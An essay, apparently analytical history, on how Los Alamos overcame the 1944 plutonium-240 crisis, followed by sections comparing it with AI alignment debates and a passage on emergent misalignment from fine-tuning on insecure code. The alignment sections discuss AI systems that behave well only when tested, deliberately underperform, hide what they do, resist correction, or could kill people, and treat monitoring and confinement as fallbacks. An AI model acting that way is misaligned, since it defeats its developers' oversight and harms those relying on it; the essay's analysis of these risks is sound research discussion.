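The laboratory met the February schedule for the test, but not for the work that was supposed to come before it. The full-size implosion was more than ten weeks late. The test took place four days early because Groves wanted a result for Potsdam, which left even less time to act on anything Creutz's experiment might have revealed.

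Groves's forecast of August 1944 was too optimistic about implosion. He expected to have between five and eleven bombs within a period that ended about two weeks before the laboratory tested its first device. Slow progress with lenses explains only part of the shortfall. Hanford's plutonium did not reach Los Alamos in large quantities until April, so plutonium bombs could not have been ready in March even if implosion had worked sooner. The forecast also allowed for uranium implosion bombs, which the laboratory gave up the following winter.

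## Why it was solved in time: explanations given since 1945

In July 1944 no experimental result gave Los Alamos good reason to expect a plutonium bomb, but a year later it exploded one. Historians and management scholars mostly attribute this to what the project already had when the plutonium gun failed, such as a second method, a second bomb material, a great deal of money and unusually able people. They weigh these factors differently, and some allow that luck may have played a part.

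### The official history

David Hawkins, a philosopher who had worked as an administrative aide at Los Alamos, finished the wartime volume of the official history in August 1946, but the laboratory did not distribute it until December 1961. He presented it as a record and not an interpretation, but he and his colleagues do offer an explanation, writing that in the summer of 1944 the laboratory had "strong reserves of techniques, of trained manpower, and of morale". In the preface, Hawkins gives Oppenheimer a large share of the credit because he understood that the staff needed a common purpose and did all he could to foster it.

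The reserves of technique and manpower are easy to confirm, since the laboratory already had implosion test sites, punched-card machines and the people freed from the plutonium gun. Morale is harder to check. Hawkins himself describes gloom in the spring and summer of 1944, and says he left out many personal matters because an official record had to rest on objective evidence. He believed these omissions did not seriously distort the picture, but his volume is still weak evidence about how united the staff were.

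Openness inside the laboratory is easier to trace. The Army usually protected secrets by telling people only what their own jobs required, a practice many of the scientists had met in other war research and thought harmful. At Los Alamos, the document room worked on the principle that anyone who could work better with information should have it. This helped once implosion drew in every division, since the explosives staff, the theorists and the nuclear physicists all needed one another's results. But the laboratory had been almost as open in 1943, when implosion was making little progress, so openness cannot explain why the following year went so much better.

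### Overlapping methods

*Critical Assembly* (Hoddeson et al., 1993), a technical history of the wartime laboratory, puts more weight on how the staff did research. It describes how scientists, engineers and soldiers working under wartime deadlines together created a new approach to large-scale research. They used several overlapping methods on each question, and people's responsibilities could change overnight. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes the book's judgement that the most notable and costly example of multiple approaches was plutonium itself, which the project took up as a backup for uranium-235.

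Overlap helped Bacher's division, which could check one record of a test against another. In 1943, Neddermeyer's group mostly had only the recovered metal to study. The laboratory did not keep every approach open, however. In February 1945 it dropped its backup designs for the implosion bomb because it could not finish them all by July.

In a 2019 article, the management scholars Thomas Gillier and Sylvain Lenfle looked more closely at the experiments. According to a summary in R&D Today, they found that the first crude tests led at the same time to better tests, recommendations from theory and new experiments, so that it is nearly impossible to say which came first. This describes the last year of the war better than the year before, when the theorists were calculating the effect of a smooth wave that the experimenters could not make.

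### Competing, switching and combining

Lenfle asks what managers should do when they cannot list the risks in advance. He starts from work done in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. Economists there argued that when nobody can tell which design will work, it may be cheaper to start several and drop the weaker ones as estimates improve. Richard Nelson made this case in 1959, using the atomic bomb as his example. He thought the approach suited projects in which science could not settle the choice and there was too little time to try the options one after another. RAND researchers also concluded that each option beyond the third or fourth added little.

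Lenfle agrees that relying on one method in 1942 would have been unreasonable. Conant made the same point about uranium separation that spring, warning that discarding a method early might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". But Lenfle argues that only having the methods compete had led to a dead end by the summer of 1944. The project had plutonium on the way but no bomb design for it, and it had a gun but not enough enriched uranium for it.

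In his account, the project's leaders overcame the crisis because they stopped treating the options as rivals. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested to Groves that thermal diffusion, a process the project had earlier passed over, could supply slightly enriched uranium to the other plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a plant. By the following spring Oak Ridge was passing uranium through three processes in turn instead of choosing the best one. The processes could be combined because each raised the proportion of uranium-235. Los Alamos could not combine a gun and an implosion in the same way, so Oppenheimer moved people from the gun to implosion.

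He did so more cautiously than the decision of 17 July suggests. The next day he wrote to Groves that the interpretation of the spontaneous fission results might not be completely correct. He wanted work on purification and the plutonium gun to stop at once, but in a way that let the laboratory resume it at any time in the next month with no more than a month lost. No essential staff were to leave the project in that period. For a few weeks the plutonium gun was in effect the reserve method, in case Segrè's group was wrong.

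Lenfle's account of the switch fits the evidence well, but his description of the project as full of unknown unknowns, variables that nobody could have recognized beforehand, fits less well. Some of the uncertainty was of that kind, and Groves was horrified in October 1942 to learn that the scientists' estimate of the material needed for a bomb might be wrong by a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer told to expect between ten and a thousand guests. But the physicists had recognized spontaneous fission as a variable before Los Alamos opened, and some had warned of plutonium-240 in 1943, though they lacked the numbers. It is easier for a manager to order a measurement of something people already suspect than to prepare for something nobody has imagined.

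The evidence for the parallel approach also comes from a famous success, which Nelson used as an illustration in 1959 and Lenfle in 2011. They would not have chosen a project that ran several methods side by side and failed.

### Money, an early sample and a few people

Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford, argues in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that time was a tighter constraint than money, so the leaders could afford to pursue every route at once. He puts the cost of the American programme at $1.83 billion, about nine days of American spending on the war. Roughly 60 per cent went to Oak Ridge, 20 per cent to Hanford and 4 per cent to Los Alamos.

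The project's funding explains why it had a plutonium supply and a uranium gun at all. It explains less about implosion, which was short of machinists, lens moulds and experienced physicists more than money. Ord makes a similar point when he separates "insight" from "grind". Research took only about 8 per cent of the project's budget, but no budget could produce many more first-rate scientists within a few years. In his view, the uranium work, once under way, was mostly a matter of industrial labour, so the project could move its scientists to plutonium with little loss to the uranium work.

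The Clinton reactor took about 1 per cent of the budget but supplied the plutonium that revealed the problem early. DuPont built it while already designing Hanford, so it came too late to guide much of the construction there. Without it, however, Segrè's group would have had no reactor plutonium until Hanford's first delivery in February 1945, ten months after the sample that raised the alarm, and Los Alamos would probably have kept giving Thin Man, the plutonium gun, much of its effort through the autumn and winter. The group's measurement was also unusually decisive, because anyone who knew how fast a gun could fire could work out what it meant for Thin Man. Implosion tests produced no result as clear before Trinity, and the staff misread a full-scale trial as a failure two days beforehand.

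The physicists at least knew what implosion had to achieve. They could calculate how fast and how evenly the metal had to move, and judge their progress by how far each test fell short. But they could not know whether any method would reach the target. Ord compares a government's spending on an unproven bomb to an auction in which every bidder pays and only the winner gets anything.

Ord also thinks that implosion probably would not have been ready in time without three people: von Neumann, Kistiakowsky and Edward Teller. The case for von Neumann is strong because the laboratory's view of implosion changed when he visited. Kistiakowsky ran explosives development for the whole of the last year. Teller is a doubtful choice. Hawkins and colleagues record that he led the theoretical group on implosion in the spring of 1944, but that Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist from the British project,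 replaced him in June. Teller then set up a separate group. Peierls took over before the laboratory gave up the plutonium gun, so Teller did not lead the implosion theorists during the crisis year.

One could as easily name Neddermeyer, who kept pursuing implosion when almost nobody else wanted it, or Christy, whose solid core made the bomb less sensitive to uneven compression. Ord concedes that his longer list of influential people is subjective and biased towards those whose actions turned out to matter. He treats the five wartime bomb programmes as a natural experiment, but they cannot test this claim. No other country developed implosion during the war, and the Soviet Union learned the details from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for it, so nobody knows how long a laboratory without von Neumann would have taken.

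### If nobody had studied implosion before July 1944

If Oppenheimer had never set up Neddermeyer's group and von Neumann had never come, somebody would still have proposed implosion when the plutonium gun failed. Hawkins and colleagues write that the idea of something like it "had entered several heads" before Los Alamos opened, and Tolman had raised it in 1942. But the laboratory would have had no casting plant, no working test methods and no calculations. It would also not have known that detonation waves from separate starting points collide and spoil the collapse, which its staff did not see clearly until the spring of 1944.

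Los Alamos could have made up some of this lost time. The first lens test, reliable detonators and the solid core all came after the summer of 1944, and a laboratory that gave implosion its full attention would have learned faster than Neddermeyer's small group had. A delay of about six months seems a reasonable guess, but a much shorter one would have changed the outcome. Los Alamos tested its device 24 days before the Nagasaki bombing and 29 days before Japan surrendered, so a test one month later would have come after the actual date of surrender.

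Having implosion in reserve is therefore the most plausible necessary cause. The reason it was ready is less reassuring, because the laboratory expanded the work only when von Neumann made implosion look better than the gun. If implosion had remained just a precaution, probably only a handful of people would have worked on it, firing explosives in a gully, and Los Alamos would have been only slightly better prepared than if it had done nothing.

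### If there had been no uranium route

The uranium gun gave the United States a bomb that did not need implosion. Without Oak Ridge's enriched uranium, implosion would have been the only option left at the meeting of 17 July.

Popp, de Klerk and Reed used the Manhattan Project's costs, staff and facilities to estimate what Germany might have done during the war. They conclude that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb, but might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun an aggressive, coordinated project by about mid-1940. German reactors would also have made plutonium-240, so the project would have met the same obstacle as the Manhattan Project, without a uranium bomb to fall back on.

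The Americans would probably have kept going in July 1944 even without a uranium bomb to fall back on. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs*, Groves did not want to lose the time and money already spent on plutonium, and he would have been even less willing to write off the whole project. Implosion might have gained some people from Parsons's division. But it would have lost the Water Boiler, which ran on enriched uranium and whose success was an early check on the theorists' methods for calculating critical masses.

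On balance, the uranium route did little to solve implosion. It mattered because it limited the loss if implosion failed, which must have made it easier for Oppenheimer to put most of the laboratory into a method that might not work. This protection was incomplete, because the gun was useless until Oak Ridge could supply enough enriched uranium for it. Lenfle thinks that combining the separation processes very probably saved the uranium bomb.

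### If the physicists had foreseen plutonium-240 in 1942

Ord suggests that foresight might have done harm, because implosion was so difficult that the Americans might well have abandoned plutonium if they had accurately foreseen the problem.

Knowing about plutonium-240 earlier could have led the project to abandon plutonium, most plausibly in November 1942, when Chadwick's doubts about impurities reached Conant. The committee that Groves set up could answer those doubts by proposing better chemistry, but chemistry could not have removed plutonium-240. Taking the uranium out of the reactors early would have limited how much of the isotope formed. But its share grows in proportion to the irradiation, so cutting the neutron background a hundredfold would have meant processing about a hundred times as much uranium for each gram of plutonium. Ord puts the uranium used in the plutonium programme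 at about 500 tonnes, so the same output would have required about 50,000 tonnes. Implosion was then little more than Tolman's suggestion, and DuPont had not yet begun construction, so a sensible committee could have recommended putting everything into uranium.

The project's leaders kept the plutonium program going in July 1944, when implosion looked unlikely to work, but by then DuPont had nearly finished the first Hanford reactor. They would have had much less to lose by stopping in 1942, so their decision in 1944 does not count against Ord's view.

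Their habits do count against him. Groves already preferred to build several designs at once when none stood out. The uranium processes were not much more certain than plutonium at that point, and dropping plutonium would have left the whole project depending on them. It is also hard to see how anyone could have predicted the problem accurately before there was any plutonium-240 to measure. In 1942 people could only have suspected it, and when researchers did voice that suspicion in 1943, nobody proposed giving up Hanford because of it.

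A well-argued suspicion in 1942 would more likely have brought implosion forward, because Oppenheimer would have had a reason to staff Neddermeyer's group properly from the start instead of waiting for von Neumann to make the method attractive. Ord's argument holds for a few weeks at the end of 1942, and only if the committee had numbers that did not yet exist.

### What "in time" meant

The project began as a race with Germany. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Peierls told the British government that the most effective reply to a German atomic bomb would be the threat of a similar one. Germany surrendered in May 1945, before either American bomb was ready. Both came too late to deter a German bomb, but Germany had not built one. *Final Bomb Design*, a page of the Department of Energy's history, reports that in November 1944 the Allied intelligence mission ALSOS found evidence that the German programme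 had not gone beyond research. Groves and his advisers had already turned their attention to Japan that summer.

Los Alamos also had its own deadline, the arrival of usable quantities of bomb material. The uranium gun was ready well before its uranium arrived, but implosion missed the deadline. Plutonium was arriving in large quantities from April 1945, and the test did not take place until July.

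When people say that Los Alamos solved implosion in time, they mean before Japan surrendered. Nobody in 1944 knew when that would be. The Army Air Forces could not wait to find out, and according to Gosling they began training bomber crews in Utah in September 1944, when the laboratory had no clear path to a finished weapon. If Japan had surrendered in June 1945, historians would be explaining why the same people, doing the same work at the same speed, were too late.

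The bomb dropped on Hiroshima was a uranium gun, so the first use of an atomic bomb did not depend on implosion. Implosion allowed a second bomb to be dropped within days, on Nagasaki, and a steady supply to follow. Ord reports that the next plutonium bomb would have been ready about ten days after the Nagasaki bombing and another ten days after that, whereas Groves had expected only one or two more uranium gun bombs by the end of 1945. It is unclear whether the second bomb hastened the surrender, because the Soviet Union attacked Japanese forces in Manchuria on the same day.

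### Xenon at Hanford

Ten weeks after Los Alamos gave up the plutonium gun, the plutonium programme ran into another surprise. The first Hanford reactor started at the end of September 1944, but within about a day it began to lose power, until the chain reaction stopped. Some hours later the reactor could run again, but its power fell as before.

Fermi and John Wheeler, a physicist working with DuPont, traced this to xenon-135. Fission produces iodine-135, which decays into this gas over several hours. Xenon-135 absorbs slow neutrons far more readily than uranium does, so as it built up it absorbed the neutrons that kept the reaction going. Its half-life is about nine hours, so most of it had decayed once the reactor had been off for long enough. Earlier reactors had run at much lower power and made too little xenon for anyone to notice. Similarly, cyclotron samples had contained too little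 plutonium-240 to cause concern.

The reactor could keep running despite the xenon because DuPont's engineers had built it with a margin. The physicists had asked for 1,500 tubes of uranium, but the engineers built 2,004, and filling the extra tubes supplied enough fuel to overcome the effect. Nobody had to invent anything, and the engineers did not need to know in advance what the margin was for. Project officials still thought the effect worth hiding from rivals. Ord describes how a sentence about it slipped into the first release of the government's report on the bomb in August 1945. Officials removed it from the second release, and Soviet readers who compared the two saw from the deletion that it mattered.

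The one-third margin at Hanford was enough because the error was that size. Thin Man would have needed a gun at least a hundred times as fast. No engineer builds in that much reserve, so only a different method could solve the problem.

### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a thermonuclear bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light nuclei. Ord explains that scientists at Los Alamos had expected an explosion equal to about 5 million tons of TNT. They had assumed that lithium-7, one of the two lithium isotopes in the fuel, would contribute nothing. It contributed more energy than the other isotope, and the explosion was about three times as powerful as predicted. Ord writes that this caused "a minor international incident", which is too mild, since the fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of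 a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

The table compares the three surprises.

| Surprise | Size of the error | How people found out | What absorbed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium-240, 1944 | Neutron background several hundred times too high for the gun | Milligram samples from a pilot reactor, ten months before Hanford's first delivery | Another method, already under study |
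| Xenon-135, 1944 | The reactor could not keep running with the planned fuel | The first full-scale reactor lost power within about a day | A third more fuel tubes |
| Lithium-7, 1954 | Explosion about three times as powerful as predicted | The full-scale test itself | Nothing |

The Bravo scientists had at least as much talent and money as their wartime predecessors, and they knew more physics. But they learned of their mistake from the explosion, when it was too late for a margin or a second method to help. The wartime project got its two warnings from a tiny plutonium sample in a counting chamber and from a reactor that shut down on its own.

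Ord compares the Bravo error with an earlier calculation, in which Bethe and Konopinski concluded before Trinity that an atomic explosion could not set the atmosphere on fire. He points out that the laboratory spent longer on the Bravo calculation, understood the reactions better, and still got it wrong. He argues that for a risk like igniting the atmosphere, the chance of a major error should have been below 1 per cent, and he doubts that it was. The Bravo calculation was wrong by a factor of three, but this does not show how large an error the atmospheric calculation could have tolerated, so Bravo cannot settle whether it was safe to proceed in 1945. Wartime secrecy also kept anyone outside the project from checking the physicists' work, and nobody could have run a small version of the experiment first.

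## What the episode has been taken to show about AI alignment

Few people who write about AI discuss the plutonium crisis. *The Most Valuable Takeaways for AI From the Manhattan Project*, a 2023 essay from the investment firm Bain Capital Ventures, is an exception and has a section on it. Ord draws lessons from the bomb for any technology that might transform the world, and AI is only one of his examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that a superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, writes about how well nuclear physicists could predict what they were building, using Fermi's first reactor as his main example. None of them applies the crisis to alignment.

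### A nearly hopeless problem, solved in a year

An essay from Bain Capital Ventures lists the crisis among several problems that might have delayed the bomb indefinitely or ended the project. It concludes that nobody can predict how long a technology will take while it still needs a scientific breakthrough, and that people discover the hard problems only by building. Both lessons are about when very capable AI will arrive, and the essay does not mention alignment.

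The essay also claims that nobody who started on the project in 1942 foresaw the crisis. The warnings of 1943 make that claim slightly too strong, but only reactor plutonium showed how serious the problem was. The weaker claim still supports the firm's advice to build, although a firm that makes its money by funding builders would be expected to favor that advice.

The hopeful case about alignment also draws on the state of Los Alamos in July 1944, when implosion was the only option left for plutonium and did not yet work. The staff could not have given a good description of a working plutonium bomb that month, but one was possible, and they succeeded a year later. Alignment researchers similarly can't describe a method that they would all trust with a system far more capable than people, and many of them are gloomy about it. But a field can be in that state one year before it succeeds or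 fifty, so the gloom is weak evidence in either direction.

A surprise can also help by showing people what to work on. Implosion had been one project among many, but within weeks of the July decision it was the laboratory's main work. In *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak discusses the Manhattan Project's "many unexpected obstacles" and credits its success to having enough talented people in one place exchanging ideas. If a surprise in alignment stopped the leading AI companies, it might bring in many talented people who had never worked on the subject.

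The comparison with AI depends on the surprise forcing developers to stop. A plutonium gun would have predetonated, so everyone who wanted the weapon also wanted the problem solved. Some faults in AI are similar. Barak argues that safety and capability are not fundamentally opposed, citing self-driving cars, which become safer as they become more capable. A company can't sell a car that keeps crashing, but it could sell a system that served its customers well and pursued some other goal when nobody was checking. That fault would not keep the product off the market, so the company might have to decide to stop on its own.

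Van Merwijk (March 2022) gave another reply in *Manhattan project for aligned AI*. He imagined a crash programme with a budget of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars and dozens of the best AI scientists. He thought it would fail if it started in the intellectual conditions of the time, because the scientists would not share an understanding of the problem and would have too little of a roadmap. He doubted that even 40 well-funded and highly motivated people could solve the problem in a few years.

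Los Alamos had no roadmap for implosion in July 1944 either, but its staff agreed about what was wrong and what a solution had to achieve. Van Merwijk's doubts about motivation may be out of date, since he wrote before chatbots made AI safety a public subject. His doubt about a shared understanding of the problem is more serious, because funding can't create that understanding.

### What theory could and could not predict

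The sceptical case starts with the maturity of nuclear physics. Under van Merwijk's post, a commenter called sanxiyn wrote that the theory of the bomb was considerably more advanced in 1942 than the theory of aligned AI is now. The commenter argued that the only numbers missing for the uranium bomb were the critical mass and the rate at which plants could separate uranium-235, and that dividing the first by the second gave the time the project needed. Van Merwijk agreed that the bomb's theory was far ahead. Barak similarly contrasts the bomb, which was hard to build but fairly easy to predict, with AI systems, whose abilities nobody can say much about beyond the near term. One of his readers compared the state of AI to a world in which people had discovered fission before Newton or Galileo.

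When someone remarked on Twitter that the first nuclear weapons worked on the first try, Yudkowsky replied that their makers had "analytic precise prediction of desired outcomes and of each intervening step", and that the makers of artificial general intelligence (AGI) have nothing close to it.

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a longer version. Fermi's team built the first reactor under the stands of a sports ground in the middle of Chicago, with few of the precautions that people would now expect. Before the final control rod movement, Fermi announced that the radioactivity would climb without leveling off. It then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing by a factor of about 16,000, before he shut the reactor down.

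Each generation of fissions in Fermi's reactor produced about 1.0006 times as many neutrons as the one before. At only about 1.0065, the reaction would have run away too fast for anyone to control. Fermi knew where that point was and stopped well short of it. *If Anyone Builds It* attributes the safe outcome to this understanding, and adds that nobody can model AI "even a fraction as well".

The claim holds for Fermi's reactor but not for the plutonium bomb. The project's physicists did not predict the neutron background of reactor plutonium, which forced them to abandon a bomb design. They also did not predict the xenon poisoning at Hanford, and they underestimated the Trinity explosion. So they did not have a precise prediction of each intervening step.

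*If Anyone Builds It* concedes part of this, saying that Fermi could have been wrong and that he avoided many complications of more powerful reactors by running his at low power. Its example of a nuclear surprise is Castle Bravo, which came nine years after the war. Plutonium-240 is a harder case for Yudkowsky because it surprised the same people whose foresight he praises, in the same years.

A narrower version of his argument still holds despite the crisis. The physicists had to measure the spontaneous fission rate of reactor plutonium, but as soon as they had, they could use theory to work out what it meant for Thin Man. Alignment researchers have no comparable formula for interpreting a disturbing test result. In an imaginary dialogue in the supplement, one man sees no reason to worry while scientists still disagree about where the dangerous threshold lies. The other answers that the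 disagreement is a reason to stop.

The plutonium's spontaneous fission rate ruled out the gun design, but sceptics may overestimate how much else it settled. No single measurement proved that implosion would work, and the staff's measurements conflicted with one another. The evidence on implosion, the part of the story that encourages optimists, was about as messy as evidence in machine learning.

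The physicists were also lucky that their error, if unnoticed, would have caused predetonation and a weaker explosion than they intended. The Castle Bravo scientists made the opposite error, and their bomb was more powerful than they expected. Yudkowsky fears errors that leave an AI system as capable as its developers hoped and wrong only in its aims, a kind of fault a plutonium bomb couldn't have.

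### Failures that people survive

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, argues that people will get only one try at artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. One reader of the post defined a critical try as one that is itself likely to prevent further attempts. Launching a superintelligence would qualify because it could stop anyone from launching another, for example by killing them. The same reader thought that an approaching asteroid usually sets a time limit rather than a critical try, since people might have time to send a second mission if the first failed.

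Los Alamos had a time limit, but it was not limited to one try. If the device had failed on 16 July 1945, the laboratory would have lost the plutonium in it and been delayed by some weeks, while Hanford went on producing more. The war might have ended before a second test, but a failure at Trinity would not have prevented one. The crisis therefore gives no direct evidence about how people perform when they have only one try.

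Several researchers think this matters less than Yudkowsky supposes, because people can learn a great deal before the critical try. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made that reply to an earlier version of the argument, published by Yudkowsky in 2022. Sam Marks, another researcher, added that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to correct them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote that people still get to learn from failures that don't kill everyone. Most of the work on implosion allowed this kind of learning. The staff practised on other metals for two years and used plutonium in a full device only once before Nagasaki.

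Commenters defending Yudkowsky answered that the question was whether people would learn enough, and that he had never denied they would learn something. One compared the exchange to asking whether a painter will sell enough pictures to cover the rent, and being told that selling pictures brings in money. Another accepted this logic but pointed out that the disagreement is then about quantities, mainly how much of what people learn from weaker systems still applies to stronger ones, and that the post has no argument that could settle it.

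None of them mentions the plutonium samples, which bear directly on this question. Segrè's reassuring measurements of cyclotron plutonium were correct but did not carry over to plutonium from a reactor. This supports Yudkowsky's view, since careful work on a small early version led to a wrong conclusion about the full-scale product.

The next part of the story supports Marks. Plutonium from the Clinton pilot reactor showed the problem in a mild form months before Hanford's first delivery, and the physicists could extrapolate because plutonium-240's share rises in proportion to the irradiation. If the isotope had appeared only above some threshold that the Clinton reactor never reached, the pilot plant would have misled them too. So an intermediate system gives a useful warning if the fault grows steadily with scale, but nobody has a comparable law for how the goals of AI systems change with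 scale.

### A material that did not react

Plutonium also could not respond to the people studying it. One reader of Yudkowsky's post restated his argument in terms of control engineering, saying that people lose control of a system when it goes off course faster than they can correct it. The reader wrote that an AI system makes this worse because it can act faster than people can respond, interfere with attempts to correct it, and hide what it is doing, for instance by deliberately doing badly on a test.

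Segrè's group had plenty of trouble with false signals from electric lights and cosmic rays, but this interference wasn't deliberate, and the group could find and remove each source of error to get the true count. An AI system that recognizes a test and behaves well because of it is a different problem, because repeating the test more carefully would give the same reassuring result. The developers would become more confident without learning anything new about the system.

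The obvious reply is to stop relying on behaviour. Another commenter put much of their remaining hope in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because it might catch trouble early enough to turn a critical failure into an ordinary one. This is closer to what Segrè did, since he measured a property of the material instead of waiting to see how a bomb performed. Interpretability works only if the system can't also shape what researchers see inside it. The sceptic's point applies only to systems that can recognize a test and have some reason to exploit it. In a simpler system, testing doesn't change the fault, just as it didn't change the plutonium-240, so ordinary experiments can find it.

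### One bet among several

Some people see hardly any crisis in the same events. The commenter sanxiyn, responding to van Merwijk's post, describes reactors, plutonium and implosion as gambles taken to save time, and argues that the project would have produced atomic bombs without them. Ord's point that the Americans pursued every route at once fits this reading.

This account is persuasive, because the uranium gun would have destroyed Hiroshima even if implosion had never worked. On this account, the episode shows that a programme with a sound alternative can withstand a nasty surprise, but it is weak evidence about whether people can solve nearly hopeless problems on a deadline.

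How much the loss of plutonium would have mattered depends on how the project's success is defined. Sanxiyn defines it as having a bomb before the war in Europe ended, and by that standard the project failed even with plutonium. Van Merwijk replies that, for a comparison with AGI, success should mean having a bomb before an Axis power did. By that standard plutonium was unnecessary, because the German programme never got beyond research. However, with uranium alone the project could have made a bomb but not many of them.

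Ord writes that the Americans had "luckily" already considered implosion when they found the problem. The uranium route did not depend on such luck, because they had planned it from the beginning as a separate way to the bomb. Someone who wants to copy the Manhattan Project's resilience should likewise plan separate routes from the beginning.

### What would count as a uranium route for alignment

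None of these writers says what the equivalent of the uranium bomb would be for alignment, but the history suggests some requirements for such a fallback. The uranium bomb reached the goal without the component that failed. The project had funded it since 1942, long before anyone needed a fallback. It was inefficient and its fuel was slow to produce, but it was good enough to use.

Having several ways of training a model probably doesn't meet these requirements. Suppose a developer trains models on human ratings, on other models' ratings, and on written principles, and checks the results of each method by watching how the models behave. All three methods would fail if a model behaved well only when watched. They resemble the variations on the gun that the ordnance staff considered in 1943, all of which plutonium-240 would have ruined.

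A shared flaw can make several methods much more likely to fail together. If three methods each have a 50 per cent chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 12.5 per cent. If there is instead a 40 per cent chance of a flaw that defeats all three, and otherwise each fails independently one time in six, each method still fails half the time overall, but the chance that all three fail is just over 40 per cent. The two sets of methods would look equally well diversified from outside.

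Interpretability is more independent of behavioural testing, but at present it is mainly a way of finding out what is wrong. That makes it more like Segrè's counting chamber than a second bomb. Confining and monitoring AI systems, so that they can do little harm even if their goals are wrong, is closer to a second bomb because it does not require alignment to have succeeded. But it works only if the system is weak enough to contain, so it would stop working at about the point where people needed it most.

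The nearest equivalent may be to keep using less capable systems that people understand better, and to accept smaller benefits while researchers work on the surprise. Like the uranium gun, this would be a cruder but more certain option. However, competitors would have to do the same. A wartime rival who ignored plutonium-240 would have built a bomb that fizzled, whereas a rival who ignored a surprise in alignment might have a product that sold well. Barak doubts that pauses would make a long-term difference, and thinks they might leave several companies or countries reaching similar capabilities at about the same time. But his objection is about the long run, and the reserve option has to last only until somebody solves the problem. That took a year at Los Alamos, but nobody knows how long competitors would have to hold back while researchers solved an alignment problem.

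### What one success is worth as evidence

Suppose an optimist thinks engineers solve 80 per cent of hard late surprises in time, and a pessimist thinks they solve 30 per cent. The success of implosion was then 80/30, or about 2.7, times as likely under the optimist's view as under the pessimist's. By Bayes' rule, an observer should multiply the odds of the optimist's view by that number. Someone who gave that view a 50 per cent chance of being right would move to 73 per cent, and someone who gave it 20 per cent would move to 40.

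That is a real change, but a single failure would more than cancel it. The probability of failure is 20 per cent on one view and 70 per cent on the other, so a failure multiplies the odds by about 0.29, and one success and one failure together multiply them by about 0.76.

The calculation also assumes that the wartime bomb and alignment belong to the same reference class, which the sceptics deny. Suppose that there is only one chance in four that they do, and that otherwise implosion had a 55 per cent chance of success whichever view is right about AI. The probability of success is then about 61 per cent on the optimist's view and about 49 per cent on the pessimist's, and the multiplier falls to about 1.25. Ord would probably accept a reduction of this kind, since he offers the bomb as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land" and warns that events might not turn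 out the same way twice.

The example is also subject to selection bias, since people write books about the Manhattan Project because it worked. If *p* is the share of surprises that engineers solve, and people are *f* times as likely to remember a failure as a success (with *f* < 1), the chance that a remembered case is a success is *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The table applies this formula to the two views, leaving aside the question of the reference class.

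| How often people remember a failure, compared with a success | Chance that a remembered case is a success, optimist's view | The same, pessimist's view | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 80 per cent | 30 per cent | 2.7 |
| Half as often | 89 per cent | 46 per cent | 1.9 |
| A tenth as often | 98 per cent | 81 per cent | 1.2 |
| Never | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 1.0 |

In the last row, a remembered success is certain whichever view is right, so hearing about one changes nothing.

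Ord's history includes several wartime failures much less famous than implosion. British and German scientists both mismeasured how well graphite slows neutrons and ruled it out for reactors. The Americans told the British about the mistake, but the Germans never found out and relied on heavy water from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. American, British and Soviet teams all gave up on centrifuges for separating uranium after practical trouble. Small teams made them work after the war with fairly minor innovations, and centrifuges became about 50 times as efficient as the other methods.

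Neither example is quite like plutonium-240. Ord says that the steps were not very difficult, and that the teams failed because they never went back to check an early measurement or design. But the examples show that a programme can also fail because of a problem nobody in it has noticed. A late surprise that everybody recognizes, as everybody at Los Alamos did by July 1944, is better than a problem that goes unnoticed.

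Pessimists also choose their cases. Yudkowsky's historical analogies include lost space probes and the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that failed to stop the German invasion in 1940. One reader objected that each side in a war gets only one try and that one side often succeeds, as the Germans did then. If people remember disasters more readily than the probes that landed safely, then famous failures, like famous successes, are weaker evidence than they seem.

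A fairer test would be to list the late surprises in many large programmes before looking at how each one ended. None of these writers has done that. Even then, someone would have to judge how hopeless each problem looked at the time, which is hard to do once the answer is known. When a commenter asked van Merwijk what chance of success he would have given the bomb as an atomic theorist in 1942, he said he could imagine anything from 5 to 95 per cent, depending on how well informed he was.

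Selection bias weakens some arguments from the case, but a single example, however it was chosen, is enough to refute the claim that a problem must take decades to solve if it looks hopeless to the experts working on it. Yudkowsky can accept this, since he argues that people working on superintelligence, unlike those at Los Alamos, won't get a second try.

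## Surprises in AI alignment in 2025 and 2026 compared with 1944

Since early 2025, AI developers have found several faults that their plans did not allow for. None arose in a situation that allowed only one try, so they are not a test of Yudkowsky's argument about superintelligence. Each can still be compared with the plutonium-240 problem by asking what the developers had expected, how they discovered the fault, what alternatives they had, whom they moved onto the problem, and whether they solved it.

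### A model trained on insecure code

In February 2025 Betley and colleagues reported an effect that researchers now call emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned language models that already behaved well, training them further on a smaller set of examples in which an assistant answered with code that contained security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, the models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

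Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on secure code, and on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. Neither produced the effect, which seems to depend on examples where the assistant hands over harmful code for no good reason. A developer who tested only the code the model wrote would have missed the larger fault.

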